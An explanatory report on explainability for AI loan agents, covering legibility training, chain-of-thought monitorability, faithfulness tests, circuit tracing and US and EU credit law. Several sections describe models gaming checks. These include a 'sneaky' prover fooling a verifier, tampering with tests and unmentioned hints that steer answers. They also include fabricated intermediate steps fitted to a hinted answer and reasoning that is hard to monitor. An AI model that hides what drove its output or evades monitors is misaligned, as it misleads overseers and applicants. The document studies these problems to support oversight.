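The gap was smaller when the models predicted which bank customers might close their accounts. RoBERTa scored 72.3% and the word-based tree 63.2%. A more complex combination of trees scored 56.7%, down from 84.5% on the examples it learned from, which suggests that it had memorised them. The researchers had converted each row of a table into a short written profile, and a simple model might have done better with the original columns.

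Interpretable models can sometimes be built for raw data. Rudin and colleagues built a neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph, such as a sparrow's head or throat, with parts of earlier photographs. It was about as accurate as the black-box models it was based on. A similar system could show a loan officer that an applicant's letter resembles five earlier letters, although that is a less convincing reason for a refusal than a debt ratio.

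For a loan application, it seems better to have a language model extract the data from the documents into a table, and a simple rule make the decision from that table. The bank gives up little accuracy on the decision because the data is tabular, and it can focus its checks on how well the model reads the documents.

### Training a model to write checkable answers

Developers can train a language model to explain its answers in a way that is easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested whether this training reduces accuracy. They used school mathematics problems with known answers and models from the GPT-4 family, which are now several generations old.

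Researchers first used reinforcement learning to train a model only to get the right answer. In this method, the model tries many solutions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable. The researchers then gave human checkers 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The checkers were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions than with the original model's. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

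The researchers' remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round went as follows:

1. The verifier studies correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems and learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover receives new problems and an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky".
3. A helpful prover earns a reward for a correct solution that convinces the verifier. A sneaky prover earns a reward for a wrong solution that convinces it.
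4. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions are as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones.
5. The researchers add the new solutions to the training material and start again with a fresh verifier.

In the version that worked best, the reward depended on how far the verifier's score was above the average for that problem. For a solution that scored 0.8 above average, the helpful prover received 0.8 if the solution was correct and −0.8 if it was wrong. The sneaky prover's rewards were reversed. Either prover received −1 for any solution that scored below average, so the reward always strongly favored convincing solutions.

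Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover became more accurate and easier for people to check. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and much more often correct, but they were correct less often than those of the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference in accuracy a "legibility tax".

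The experiment may overstate how much accuracy is lost to explainability. One model played both the helpful and the sneaky role, and the researchers suspect that learning to be sneaky made it less helpful, since its accuracy in the helpful role fell towards the end of each round. The accuracy gap also narrowed in later rounds. On the other hand, such a game is easier to run in school mathematics, where a program can check the answers, than on summaries of people's employment histories, where there is no answer key for fairness.

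The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. When the two had equal power, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to read, possibly because it could predict the verifier's mistakes. Solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check, even though no person took part in the training.

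Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding this loss of accuracy by separating the model's reasoning from its explanation. The model could reason in whatever way gets the best answer, then write a short, checkable argument for it. The loan agent already works somewhat like this, since it writes the memo only in the last step. But a memo written afterwards may leave out whatever decided the case, so this method makes the answer easier to check without showing how the model reached it.

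### Keeping the model's reasoning readable

A bank may also want to read the model's written reasoning. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues use "monitorability" to mean how accurately an observer can predict a property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task, from what the model writes. The observer is usually another model, and in this study it was mostly GPT-5 Thinking.

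To score monitorability, the researchers multiply two rates:

$$\text{share of true cases caught} \times \text{share of false cases cleared}$$

Suppose applicants' neighbourhoods influenced some loan recommendations. A monitor that catches 80% of those and clears 95% of the others scores 0.76, the product of the two rates. One that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags every recommendation scores 0, because it clears nothing.

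The researchers used three kinds of test:

- They changed something in the task, such as adding a hint, and asked whether the monitor could tell that the change had affected the answer.
- They set problems that have only a few possible routes to the solution, and asked whether the monitor could find one of them in the reasoning.
- They set tasks in which the result itself gives the model away. If a programming task is impossible and the tests still pass, the model must have tampered with them.

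OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can perform about as well as a large model that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power in total. The paper calls this extra computing a "monitorability tax".

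The tax arises because the smaller model writes much more. Suppose, for illustration, that a large model costs 10 units per token and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, or 10,000 units in total. A smaller model costs 3 units per token but needs 5,000 tokens to do equally well, or 15,000 units in total. The bank pays 50% more for reasoning it can monitor better, and it may wait longer for the answer. The extra cost may be trivial for a mortgage application that also takes up a loan officer's time, but it could matter to a company that screens millions of card payments a day.

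Accuracy may also fall slightly. The 2026 conference version of *Monitoring Monitorability* compares models at a fixed level of capability, so the only downside is the extra computing. In the longer paper, Guan and colleagues also describe the choice as giving up a little capability for much better monitorability. Either can be true, depending on how long the smaller model is allowed to reason.

Kirchner and colleagues found that training for right answers makes solutions unreadable, but this seems not to apply in the same way to larger models. Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability in the leading models they tested. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracks monitorability and task performance together during such training, and its title suggests that monitorability can improve without anyone aiming for it.

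But *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that monitorability suffers when the training reward doesn't match what developers want. For example, a bank might want correct loan memos but train the model with a reward for memos that reviewers like. Rewarding or punishing the reasoning text itself is also risky, because a model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while behaving as before. When Guan and colleagues deliberately put this kind of pressure on a model's reasoning, their tests detected the damage. OpenAI aims to avoid strong pressure of this kind in its own training and plans to report monitorability results for future reasoning models. A developer that avoids this pressure may also give up some performance to keep the model's reasoning monitorable.

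New model designs could worsen the trade-off between explainability and accuracy. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that some experimental models do part of their reasoning in lists of numbers instead of words, which makes it harder to follow. If such models prove clearly more accurate, a bank that insists on readable reasoning will have to use a less accurate model.

DiffusionGemma is a version of Google's Gemma model that refines whole blocks of text at a time instead of writing one token after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), an early test of this design, found it about as monitorable as ordinary Gemma, even though it wrote less reasoning. The researchers still suspect that some of its reasoning is hidden. They also note that the tests needed many blocks of text, which the model still works through in order, so its reasoning may have looked more readable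 than it would on shorter tasks.

Whatever the design, a bank can monitor only the reasoning its supplier returns. Guan and colleagues found that monitoring improves when the monitor asks the model follow-up questions and reads the reasoning behind its replies. This takes some extra computing time but doesn't change the original answer.

### Fixed procedures and free agents

A free agent decides which step to take next. In a fixed workflow, the bank decides the steps in advance and the language model only carries them out, which makes the work much easier to inspect. Jansen and Pehlke (2025), in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, describe an "explainability barrier" between the model's own reasoning, which nobody can follow in detail, and ordinary calculations and rules. They recommend moving as much of the decision as possible out of the model's reasoning and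 into those calculations and rules.

In the loan case, ordinary software could divide payments by income and compare the result with 43%. This would make the decision easier to explain and more accurate, because software doesn't make mistakes in division. It would not correct the misread debt figure of 2,030, because the AI model would still read the credit report.

Grari and colleagues went further with the Agentic Classification Tree (ACT), which puts yes-or-no questions in plain language around a language model. A tree for loan applications might first ask "Has the applicant missed a payment in the past year?" and then ask a different second question depending on the answer. The method finds its own questions from past examples:

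1. It starts with a neutral question that gives no hint of the task. A language model answers it for every example, which splits the examples into a "yes" group and a "no" group.
2. A formula measures how mixed each group is.
3. The language model compares the examples it sorted correctly with those it got wrong, and describes how they differ.
4. It uses this description to rewrite the question. After 10 or 20 attempts, the method keeps the question that separated the examples best.
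5. It repeats the process within each group until the groups are nearly uniform or the tree has reached its maximum depth, usually two to four questions.

The formula in the second step is the Gini impurity, which for two outcomes is

$$1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2$$

where *p* is the share of one outcome in the group. Take 100 past applications, of which the bank declined 50. The impurity is 0.5, the highest possible. Suppose a question puts 60 applications in the "yes" group, 45 of them declined, and 40 in the "no" group, 5 of them declined. The impurities are 0.375 and about 0.219. Weighted by the size of the groups, the average is about 0.31, so the question has separated the applications fairly well. A perfect question would bring it to 0.

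The researchers tested ACT on five tasks, with four small language models. The table gives accuracy in percent. The figures for ACT and the prompted model are averages over the four models, with ACT at its best settings. The prompted model uses DSPy, which searches for good worked examples to include in the instructions.

| Task | Prompted model | ACT | Tree of single words | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
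| Tell tuberculosis from a sinus allergy | 65.1 | 72.8 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Recognise spam | 97.2 | 99.0 | 92.7 | 99.3 |
| Recognise attempts to get round a chatbot's safety rules | 90.4 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 99.6 |
| Predict which bank customers will leave | 54.1 | 65.2 | 63.2 | 72.3 |
| Tell positive film reviews from negative ones | 95.2 | 95.1 | 66.8 | 92.7 |
| Average | 80.4 | 85.1 | 78.9 | 90.7 |

ACT was on average 4.7 percentage points more accurate than the same language models with DSPy's instructions, so structure improved accuracy here. But it was 5.6 points less accurate than RoBERTa, which produces no explanations. Whether explainability appears to help or hurt accuracy therefore depends on the comparison. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the strongest of the four language models on these tasks, the gap with RoBERTa narrowed to about 1.6 points, and the researchers found that ACT kept improving with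 larger models. The accuracy lost by using an inspectable tree may therefore shrink as language models get better.

The trees are also short enough to use. Even with a maximum depth of four, a decision took about three questions on average. On the tuberculosis task, the questions covered five of the nine symptoms that the researchers collected from medical sources, including weight loss and coughing up blood. A doctor could easily see that the tree has no question about chest pain and object to the omission. However, an opaque language model still answers each question, so the tree shows which answers led to the decision but not how the model arrived at them.

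ACT only sorts cases into two groups, so these results can't settle whether a fixed workflow does worse than an agent that searches files and uses tools. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) provide a more direct comparison from software engineering. In *Agentless*, they had a language model repair programs by following a fixed sequence of steps: find the fault, write several possible repairs, and test them. It solved 32% of a set of 300 real problems, more than any open-source agent had at the time, and at low cost. Models have improved greatly since then, and agents that choose their own steps have probably gained more than fixed workflows, because better models choose those steps better.

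In *Is Bash All You Need?*, agents scored lower with ready-made tools, which is newer evidence that restrictions can hurt performance. However, those tests restricted the agents' tools and still let them choose their own steps.

An inspectable workflow can still give poor results. In *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, Pehlke and Jansen (2025) had a language model apply an established planning method to a logistics project. The model listed the factors that matter and scored how strongly each affects the others, and ordinary software added up the scores to find the most influential factors. Anyone can read the list and the scores. Over 100 runs, the model's factors matched an average of 55.5% of the 26 factors that people had identified in an earlier study. The people may have missed some factors themselves, so mismatches were not necessarily errors. Still, someone who saw only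 the table of scores might not realise how much the model's list differed from the experts' list.

For a lender, the main drawback of a fixed workflow may be how it handles unusual cases. Suppose an applicant has no payslips because she lives on the proceeds of a business she sold. An agent that can choose its own steps might find the sale contract and work out her income. A workflow that expects payslips can't do this, but a well-designed one would pass the case to a loan officer. Explainability would then require more staff time, but the lender's error rate might not rise.

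### When explainability improves accuracy

Explainability can also make a system more accurate, because it helps people find and correct mistakes. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using repair notes, inspection reports and accounting records of cables dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the methods the team tried differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team gained far more by studying what the models had learned, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was produced. After the team corrected these, its most accurate models were simple ones.

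Rudin also describes a neural network for chest X-rays. Researchers noticed that it was responding to the word "portable" on some images, a word that describes the X-ray machine, not the patient. A network like this can score well at the hospital that supplied its training data and then fail at one with different equipment. Accuracy tests on the original hospital's images would not reveal the problem, because the shortcut works there.

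Simple models also give staff fewer chances to make data-entry mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error, compared with about 3% for a form with three entries. A complex model would have to be noticeably better on clean data to make up for this.

A single accuracy figure can hide failures that an explanation would reveal. Grari and colleagues tested their methods on a larger set of bank customers, about a fifth of whom had left. One prompting method scored 80.5% by predicting that every customer would stay. A manager who asked why the system had flagged particular customers as likely to leave would have learned immediately that it had flagged none.

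In all these examples, someone could check what the system was doing against outside knowledge and had the power to change the system. An explanation is much less useful if it gives the reader nothing to check. A loan officer can do little with "Debt payments are too high", but can find the swapped digits in seconds if the explanation is "Debt payments are 2,030, from page 2 of the credit report". The officer still has to look, and correcting that one memo won't help the next applicant unless the bank also finds out why the agent misread the page.

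Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate an interpretable alternative would be. A bank could do this voluntarily by running a free agent and a fixed workflow on the same past applications. The 200 files from the previous section would be enough to detect a large difference, such as the 26 points on film reviews, but not a difference of one point, which amounts to two files and could easily be chance. To measure a difference that small, the bank would probably need several thousand files.

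## Do a model's stated reasons show how it reached its output?

A model's stated reasons often leave out something that decided its output. When researchers plant a clue that changes a model's answer, the model usually doesn't mention the clue in its written reasoning. But the reasoning can still affect the answer, since removing it sometimes changes the answer too. A bank that wants to know whether an agent's stated reason is the real one has to test it, and the most practical way is to change the facts of the case and run the agent again.

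The loan agent gives reasons in two places. It may write a chain of thought before it chooses a recommendation in step 9, and it drafts the memo in step 10. The memo can't have influenced a choice the agent had already made. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a chain of thought is informative only about systems that use it to reason. The memo may still be accurate, as a loan officer's account of last week's decision may be, but people get such accounts wrong too. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices the experimenters had secretly altered.

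### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test of faithfulness in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after a set of worked examples, and reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always the same letter, such as B. The models then often chose B for the new questions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. When B was wrong, the models still wrote detailed arguments for it.

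Later researchers made the clue more explicit. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use a typical version:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the new reasoning mentions the hint. Another language model usually does this check.

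*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) applied this kind of test to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Someone who read the reasoning would usually not learn that the hint had changed the answer.

The rate varies considerably with the model and the hint. In a separate study, Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's training in long reasoning, did so 7% of the time. All these models are well over a year old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

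Real loan files can easily contain hints of this kind. Suppose a branch manager adds a note saying "I expect we'll turn this one down", and the agent's recommendation changes from approval to refusal. If the memo cites only a gap in the applicant's employment, the loan officer cannot tell from it that the note caused the change.

A model that passes the test may still give unfaithful explanations, because passing only requires including one influence that the researchers already knew about. The rest of the stated reasoning could be wrong or incomplete.

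### Cutting or altering the reasoning

In another test, Lanham and colleagues (2023) deleted parts of a model's chain of thought or put errors into it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the part they removed. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model still answers that the square root of 144 is 12 after researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12".

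Models sometimes make such errors without interference. A model may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and then use 13 in the next step without comment. In the loan case, the agent might write "2,300 / 5,000 = 64%" and then report the correct 46% in its memo. The recommendation would be right, but it wouldn't follow from the written steps. A careful reviewer can catch this kind of unfaithfulness by reading the steps, but can't detect a hint the model left out that way.

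Answers can stay the same after these changes partly because a language model does many calculations in parallel. When asked for 24 divided by 3, it may recall the answer, recognise the multiplication table for 8 and do the division at the same time. Written reasoning describes at most one of these routes, so if researchers block that route, another may produce the same answer.

This makes the test hard to interpret. If the answer stays the same, the model can reach it without the deleted step, but the step may still have contributed to the original answer. If the answer changes, the model may be behaving unpredictably because the edited text looks unlike its own writing, regardless of what the deleted step contributed.

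### The dispute over chain of thought

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation unless someone has checked it by other means. They set four conditions for a faithful one, which work as follows in the loan case:

- Each stated step makes a difference. If the memo mentions the applicant's ten years with one employer, the recommendation should be sensitive to that fact.
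- The conclusion depends on the stated reasoning. A refusal that rests on the neighbourhood fails this condition even if the memo's arithmetic is perfect.
- The reasoning includes every factor that was critical to the decision, such as the branch manager's note. It doesn't have to list every internal calculation.
- The reasoning follows the right standards, such as correct arithmetic and the bank's own policy.

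The last condition is debatable. The second memo in the first section, with its misread payments of 2,030, contained a wrong recommendation but accurately showed the reasoning that led to it. Barez and colleagues accept that a model can reason incorrectly and report that reasoning faithfully, yet they still require an explanation to be sound.

They also collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025 and had GPT-4o classify them to see how often researchers ignore the problem. About 22% relied on the written reasoning as a true account of what the model was doing. In medicine, 14 of 35 papers did so, as did 3 of 13 in law and finance, although 13 papers are too few to say much about those fields.

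Zaman and Srivastava reply that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Any short account of a huge parallel calculation has to leave things out. They reproduced the usual result on three small open models, where at least 80% of the explanations failed the hint test. They then replaced the entire chain of thought in the failed cases with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. Reasoning that left out the hint therefore still affected some of the answers.

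They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, given the question *x* and the reasoning *c*. Adding the hint turns these into *x<sub>h</sub>* and *c<sub>h</sub>*. The effects are

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

In an example with invented numbers, the agent has a 20% chance of recommending refusal when there is no note from the branch manager. When the bank adds the note but keeps the reasoning the agent wrote without it, the chance rises to 35%, a direct effect of 15 percentage points. When the bank removes the note and pastes in the reasoning the agent wrote with it, the chance is 50%, an indirect effect of 30 points. Most of the note's influence comes through reasoning that never mentions it, perhaps because the note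 led the agent to write more about the gap in employment.

With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect for every small model and task. This is good evidence that the reasoning was more than a justification written after the fact. It is less reassuring for a bank because, in the example, the text about employment affected the recommendation but would still mislead a loan officer about why the agent judged the gap so harshly. An auditor who wants to know whether staff notes sway the agent needs an explanation that is complete in the way Barez and colleagues ask for.

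Another of their arguments is weaker. They generated 128 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one explanation in a group would mention the hint. For one model with the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% for groups of 16. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its runs has about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 runs, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. A loan officer who reads one memo from that model would have only a 13% chance of seeing the hint mentioned. With less conspicuous hints, such as a label in the question's hidden data, larger groups barely raised the chance for the small models.

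Automatic checkers can also make the hint test inaccurate. In this study, the model that checked the explanations found only 31% of the mentions of the hint that people found, and most of the mentions it reported were false alarms. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their tests on explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. Still, there is some reason to doubt failure rates of 80% or more when they come from automatic checkers.

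### When the model needs its reasoning

A better defence of chain of thought is that it becomes more informative when the model can't do the task without it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that on hard enough problems a model has to write out its intermediate results, like a person doing long division on paper, because it has nowhere else to keep them. Barez and colleagues also accept that written reasoning may be more faithful on harder tasks.

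Much of the loan case is easy. A current model can probably compare 46% with 43% without writing anything down, so any reasoning it writes is optional. Written reasoning may be more informative when an applicant has three years of irregular income from several businesses, because the agent has to keep track of many figures.

How much a model's stated reasons reveal also depends on the type of answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested how well monitors could detect that a model had relied on a hint. Detection depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in words. One relevant feature of a task was whether the right answer limits the reasoning that can support it. A company's price-to-earnings ratio can be reached in only a few ways, but a lender could refuse an applicant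 over debts, income, employment or missed payments. An agent that declines an applicant for a bad reason can therefore usually cite an acceptable one from the file.

The range of tasks that models can do without written reasoning is also growing. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. A Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), says that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. Few loan applications require mathematics that difficult, so a model may be able to assess many of them without writing out its reasoning.

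In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured how well models perform without a chain of thought and how well they can control what their chain of thought contains. Models that early training had made better at predicting text performed better without written reasoning, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their reasoning. Neither measure perfectly captures how well a model can be monitored through its reasoning, but the researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better also perform better without written reasoning. Developers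 are unlikely to stop improving text prediction, so a model's written reasoning may become weaker evidence of how it reached its output, even if nobody intends this.

Training can also make a model's reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to put as much information about its output as possible into its reasoning. The method doesn't use feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. It largely restored monitorability in models whose reasoning had become uninformative. It also improved monitors' predictions for ordinary models on three benchmarks, but a bank that rents a model can't apply the method itself.

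The reasoning a bank receives may also be only a summary, since suppliers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have often given customers summaries instead of the original. A summary can leave out a hint that the full reasoning mentions, or hide a contradiction that would have alerted a reviewer. Results for full chains of thought therefore don't apply to summaries, and a bank that stores reasoning for its auditors should record whether it has the full text or a summary.

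### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers can also study the numbers a model computes as it works. In circuit tracing, they break these down into features, patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a number near 60. They then trace how the features influence one another and the output. They can check the result by suppressing a feature and seeing whether the output changes as expected.

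Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model combined features for exact addition with a kind of lookup table for sums such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Its answer was right, but its plausible explanation left out the lookup table.

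In another example, more worrying for a lender, the researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps leading to 4, including an intermediate value of 0.8. Tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. An agent could similarly fill a loan memo with figures produced to fit a recommendation it had already made. Nobody would notice unless they checked the figures against the documents.

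In *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, two quantitative analysts at Barclays, proposed using such methods in finance, for example in trading, judging the tone of financial text, and detecting bias and invented facts. They want to use a model's features to change its behaviour as well as to observe it. A bank could look for features in the loan agent that respond to the applicant's neighbourhood, suppress them, and check whether the recommendation changes. Zaman and Srivastava cite related work by Karvonen and Marks, who reduced racial and gender bias by altering a model's internal representations. This can work even when the model's written reasoning never mentions race or gender.

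None of these methods yet produces a reason a bank could give to an applicant. The detailed methods are slow and become harder to use as models and texts grow, while those that need less computation give only a rough picture or show correlations. A loan file can run to dozens of pages, far longer than a sum or a trigonometry problem. The bank would also need access to the model's internals, which suppliers of closed models rarely give.

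Even a perfect trace would show hundreds of features influencing one another, and someone would have to decide which of them amount to "your debt payments are too high". Natural language autoencoders are meant to automate this step by turning a model's internal activity into sentences. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that they are judged by how well the original activity can be reconstructed from those sentences. A description could score well without explaining why the model gave its answer.

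For now, these methods are more useful to the bank's engineers than to applicants. If the engineers find that neighbourhood features drive refusals, they have found a fault to fix, but the applicant can't use that finding as an explanation.

### Changing the facts of the loan case

The changed-case test needs no access to the model's internals. The bank reads the memo, uses it to predict what the agent will do with a slightly different application, and runs the agent on that application to check the prediction. The test applies an idea researchers call simulatability, which is that a good explanation should let a reader predict what the model will do.

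The memo in the loan case gives one reason for refusal, a debt ratio of 46% against a limit of 43%, and nothing else in the file would justify refusing. The table compares the memo's predictions with the behaviour of two imaginary agents that both produce this memo. One follows the ratio, and the other refuses everyone from the applicant's neighbourhood and approves everyone else.

| Debt payments and ratio | Neighbourhood | What the memo predicts | Agent that follows the ratio | Agent that follows the neighbourhood |
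|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 (46%) | Original | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| 2,100 (42%) | Original | Approve | Approve | Decline |
| 1,500 (30%) | Original | Approve | Approve | Decline |
| 2,300 (46%) | Different | Decline | Decline | Approve |
| 1,500 (30%) | Different | Approve | Approve | Approve |

The two agents can't be told apart from the original application in the first row. The memo's predictions are right in all four changed applications for the first agent, but in only one for the second.

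A real agent is more likely to follow the ratio in most cases and be influenced by the neighbourhood only in close ones. The bank should therefore focus its tests on ratios near 43% and run each version several times, because outputs vary. Suppose that at 42% the agent recommends refusal in 15 of 20 runs for the original neighbourhood and in 2 of 20 for the other. That difference is very unlikely to be chance, so the memo has left out an important influence on the recommendation. If the counts were 3 and 2, the bank would have no evidence of a problem, although it would need many more runs to rule out a small effect.

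The bank also has to change the address everywhere it appears, which probably includes the payslips, the bank statements and the credit report. If it changes only one of them, the agent may refer the case because the documents disagree, not because of the neighbourhood. Other details, such as a local employer or the shops on a bank statement, can still reveal the area.

The test can find only the influences that someone thinks to vary. If the branch manager's note stays in every version of the file, for example, the test can't reveal its effect. Zaman and Srivastava point out that an explanation can let a reader predict the model's answer and still omit a hint. The bank should test removing the note, the applicant's name and anything else that shouldn't matter. It should also repeat the test when the supplier changes the model, since the new version may respond to different things.

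If ordinary software applies the 43% rule, as the previous section suggested, the bank should instead run the test on the figures the model extracts. Changing the neighbourhood should leave the monthly payments at 2,300.

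## What must a business be able to explain, and to whom?

A lender must be able to give a rejected applicant the real reasons for the refusal, and to show its supervisor that it controls the system that helped make the decision. The applicant's right to reasons is binding law in the United States and the European Union, with no exception for generative AI. Supervisors rely mostly on guidance, and the main US guidance on models excludes generative AI.

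### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, the US law against discrimination in lending, entitles rejected applicants to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, usually requires lenders to notify applicants of their decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A rejection notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them.

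The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't just write that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or fell short of a qualifying score. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If the debt ratio decided the loan case, it would therefore probably be enough to give "Excessive obligations in relation to income", a reason listed on the regulation's sample form, although the two figures would be more useful to the applicant.

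Regulation B in effect requires an explanation to be faithful, not just plausible. A lender would break the rule if it relied on the memo and sent a refusal notice citing the debt ratio when the actual reason was the applicant's neighbourhood. The neighbourhood's influence could also be evidence of discrimination, because where people live is correlated with race in many American cities.

The rule is less useful when the agent misreads a document. Suppose the credit report shows payments of 2,030 and the agent reads 2,300. The bank then refuses an applicant who meets its policy, and truthfully gives excessive obligations as the reason in its notice. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that relied on a credit report to name the agency that supplied it, and to tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy and dispute errors. But the report is correct here, and unless the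 bank volunteers the figure it used, the applicant has nothing to compare with the report.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 concluded that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on the sample form when the real one isn't listed. If a lender bases a decision on where a customer shops and what they buy, giving "purchasing history" as the reason is probably too vague.

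In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, so a lender should check the current status of both circulars before citing them. The duty doesn't depend on the circulars, which only interpret the Act and the regulation. A withdrawal would mainly signal that the bureau is less likely to enforce this reading. Applicants can still sue a lender under the Act.

Regulation B does not prevent a language model from drafting the notice, but the bank needs a way to know that the stated reasons are the real ones. If ordinary software applies the 43% rule, the bank knows the reason without relying on the model. If a loan officer decides, the commentary requires the reasons to relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed. An officer who calculates the ratio from the documents and refuses the application because of it has their own reason, regardless of what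 produced the agent's output.

If an officer approves the memo without looking at the file, the bank is relying on the agent's stated reason. It would need evidence that this is the real reason, such as the changed-case test from the previous section.

### The logic of an automated decision in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit too weak. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, and the dispute went through the Austrian authorities and courts for years.

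The court held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, so a bank that uses a loan agent could not comply by sending the applicant the full trace. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the bank could tell the applicant that monthly payments of 2,150 or less would have kept the application within the limit.

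A language model can easily write that sentence, but the words "actually applied" raise the same difficulty as in the United States. A bank that uses a fixed 43% rule can state its principle and be sure that it applied it. If the bank instead lets an agent weigh the whole file freely, it has only the agent's account of the principles it applied, and the hint experiments give little reason to accept such accounts without testing them.

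Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that objects must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests. This procedure doesn't help if the bank never had the information. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of the respondents had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it.

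The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the same court held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. That case concerned a separate agency, so it doesn't settle whether the right applies when a loan officer signs off on a recommendation from the bank's own agent. A bank whose officers follow the agent almost every time would be taking a risk if it assumed that their signatures were enough to avoid the right.

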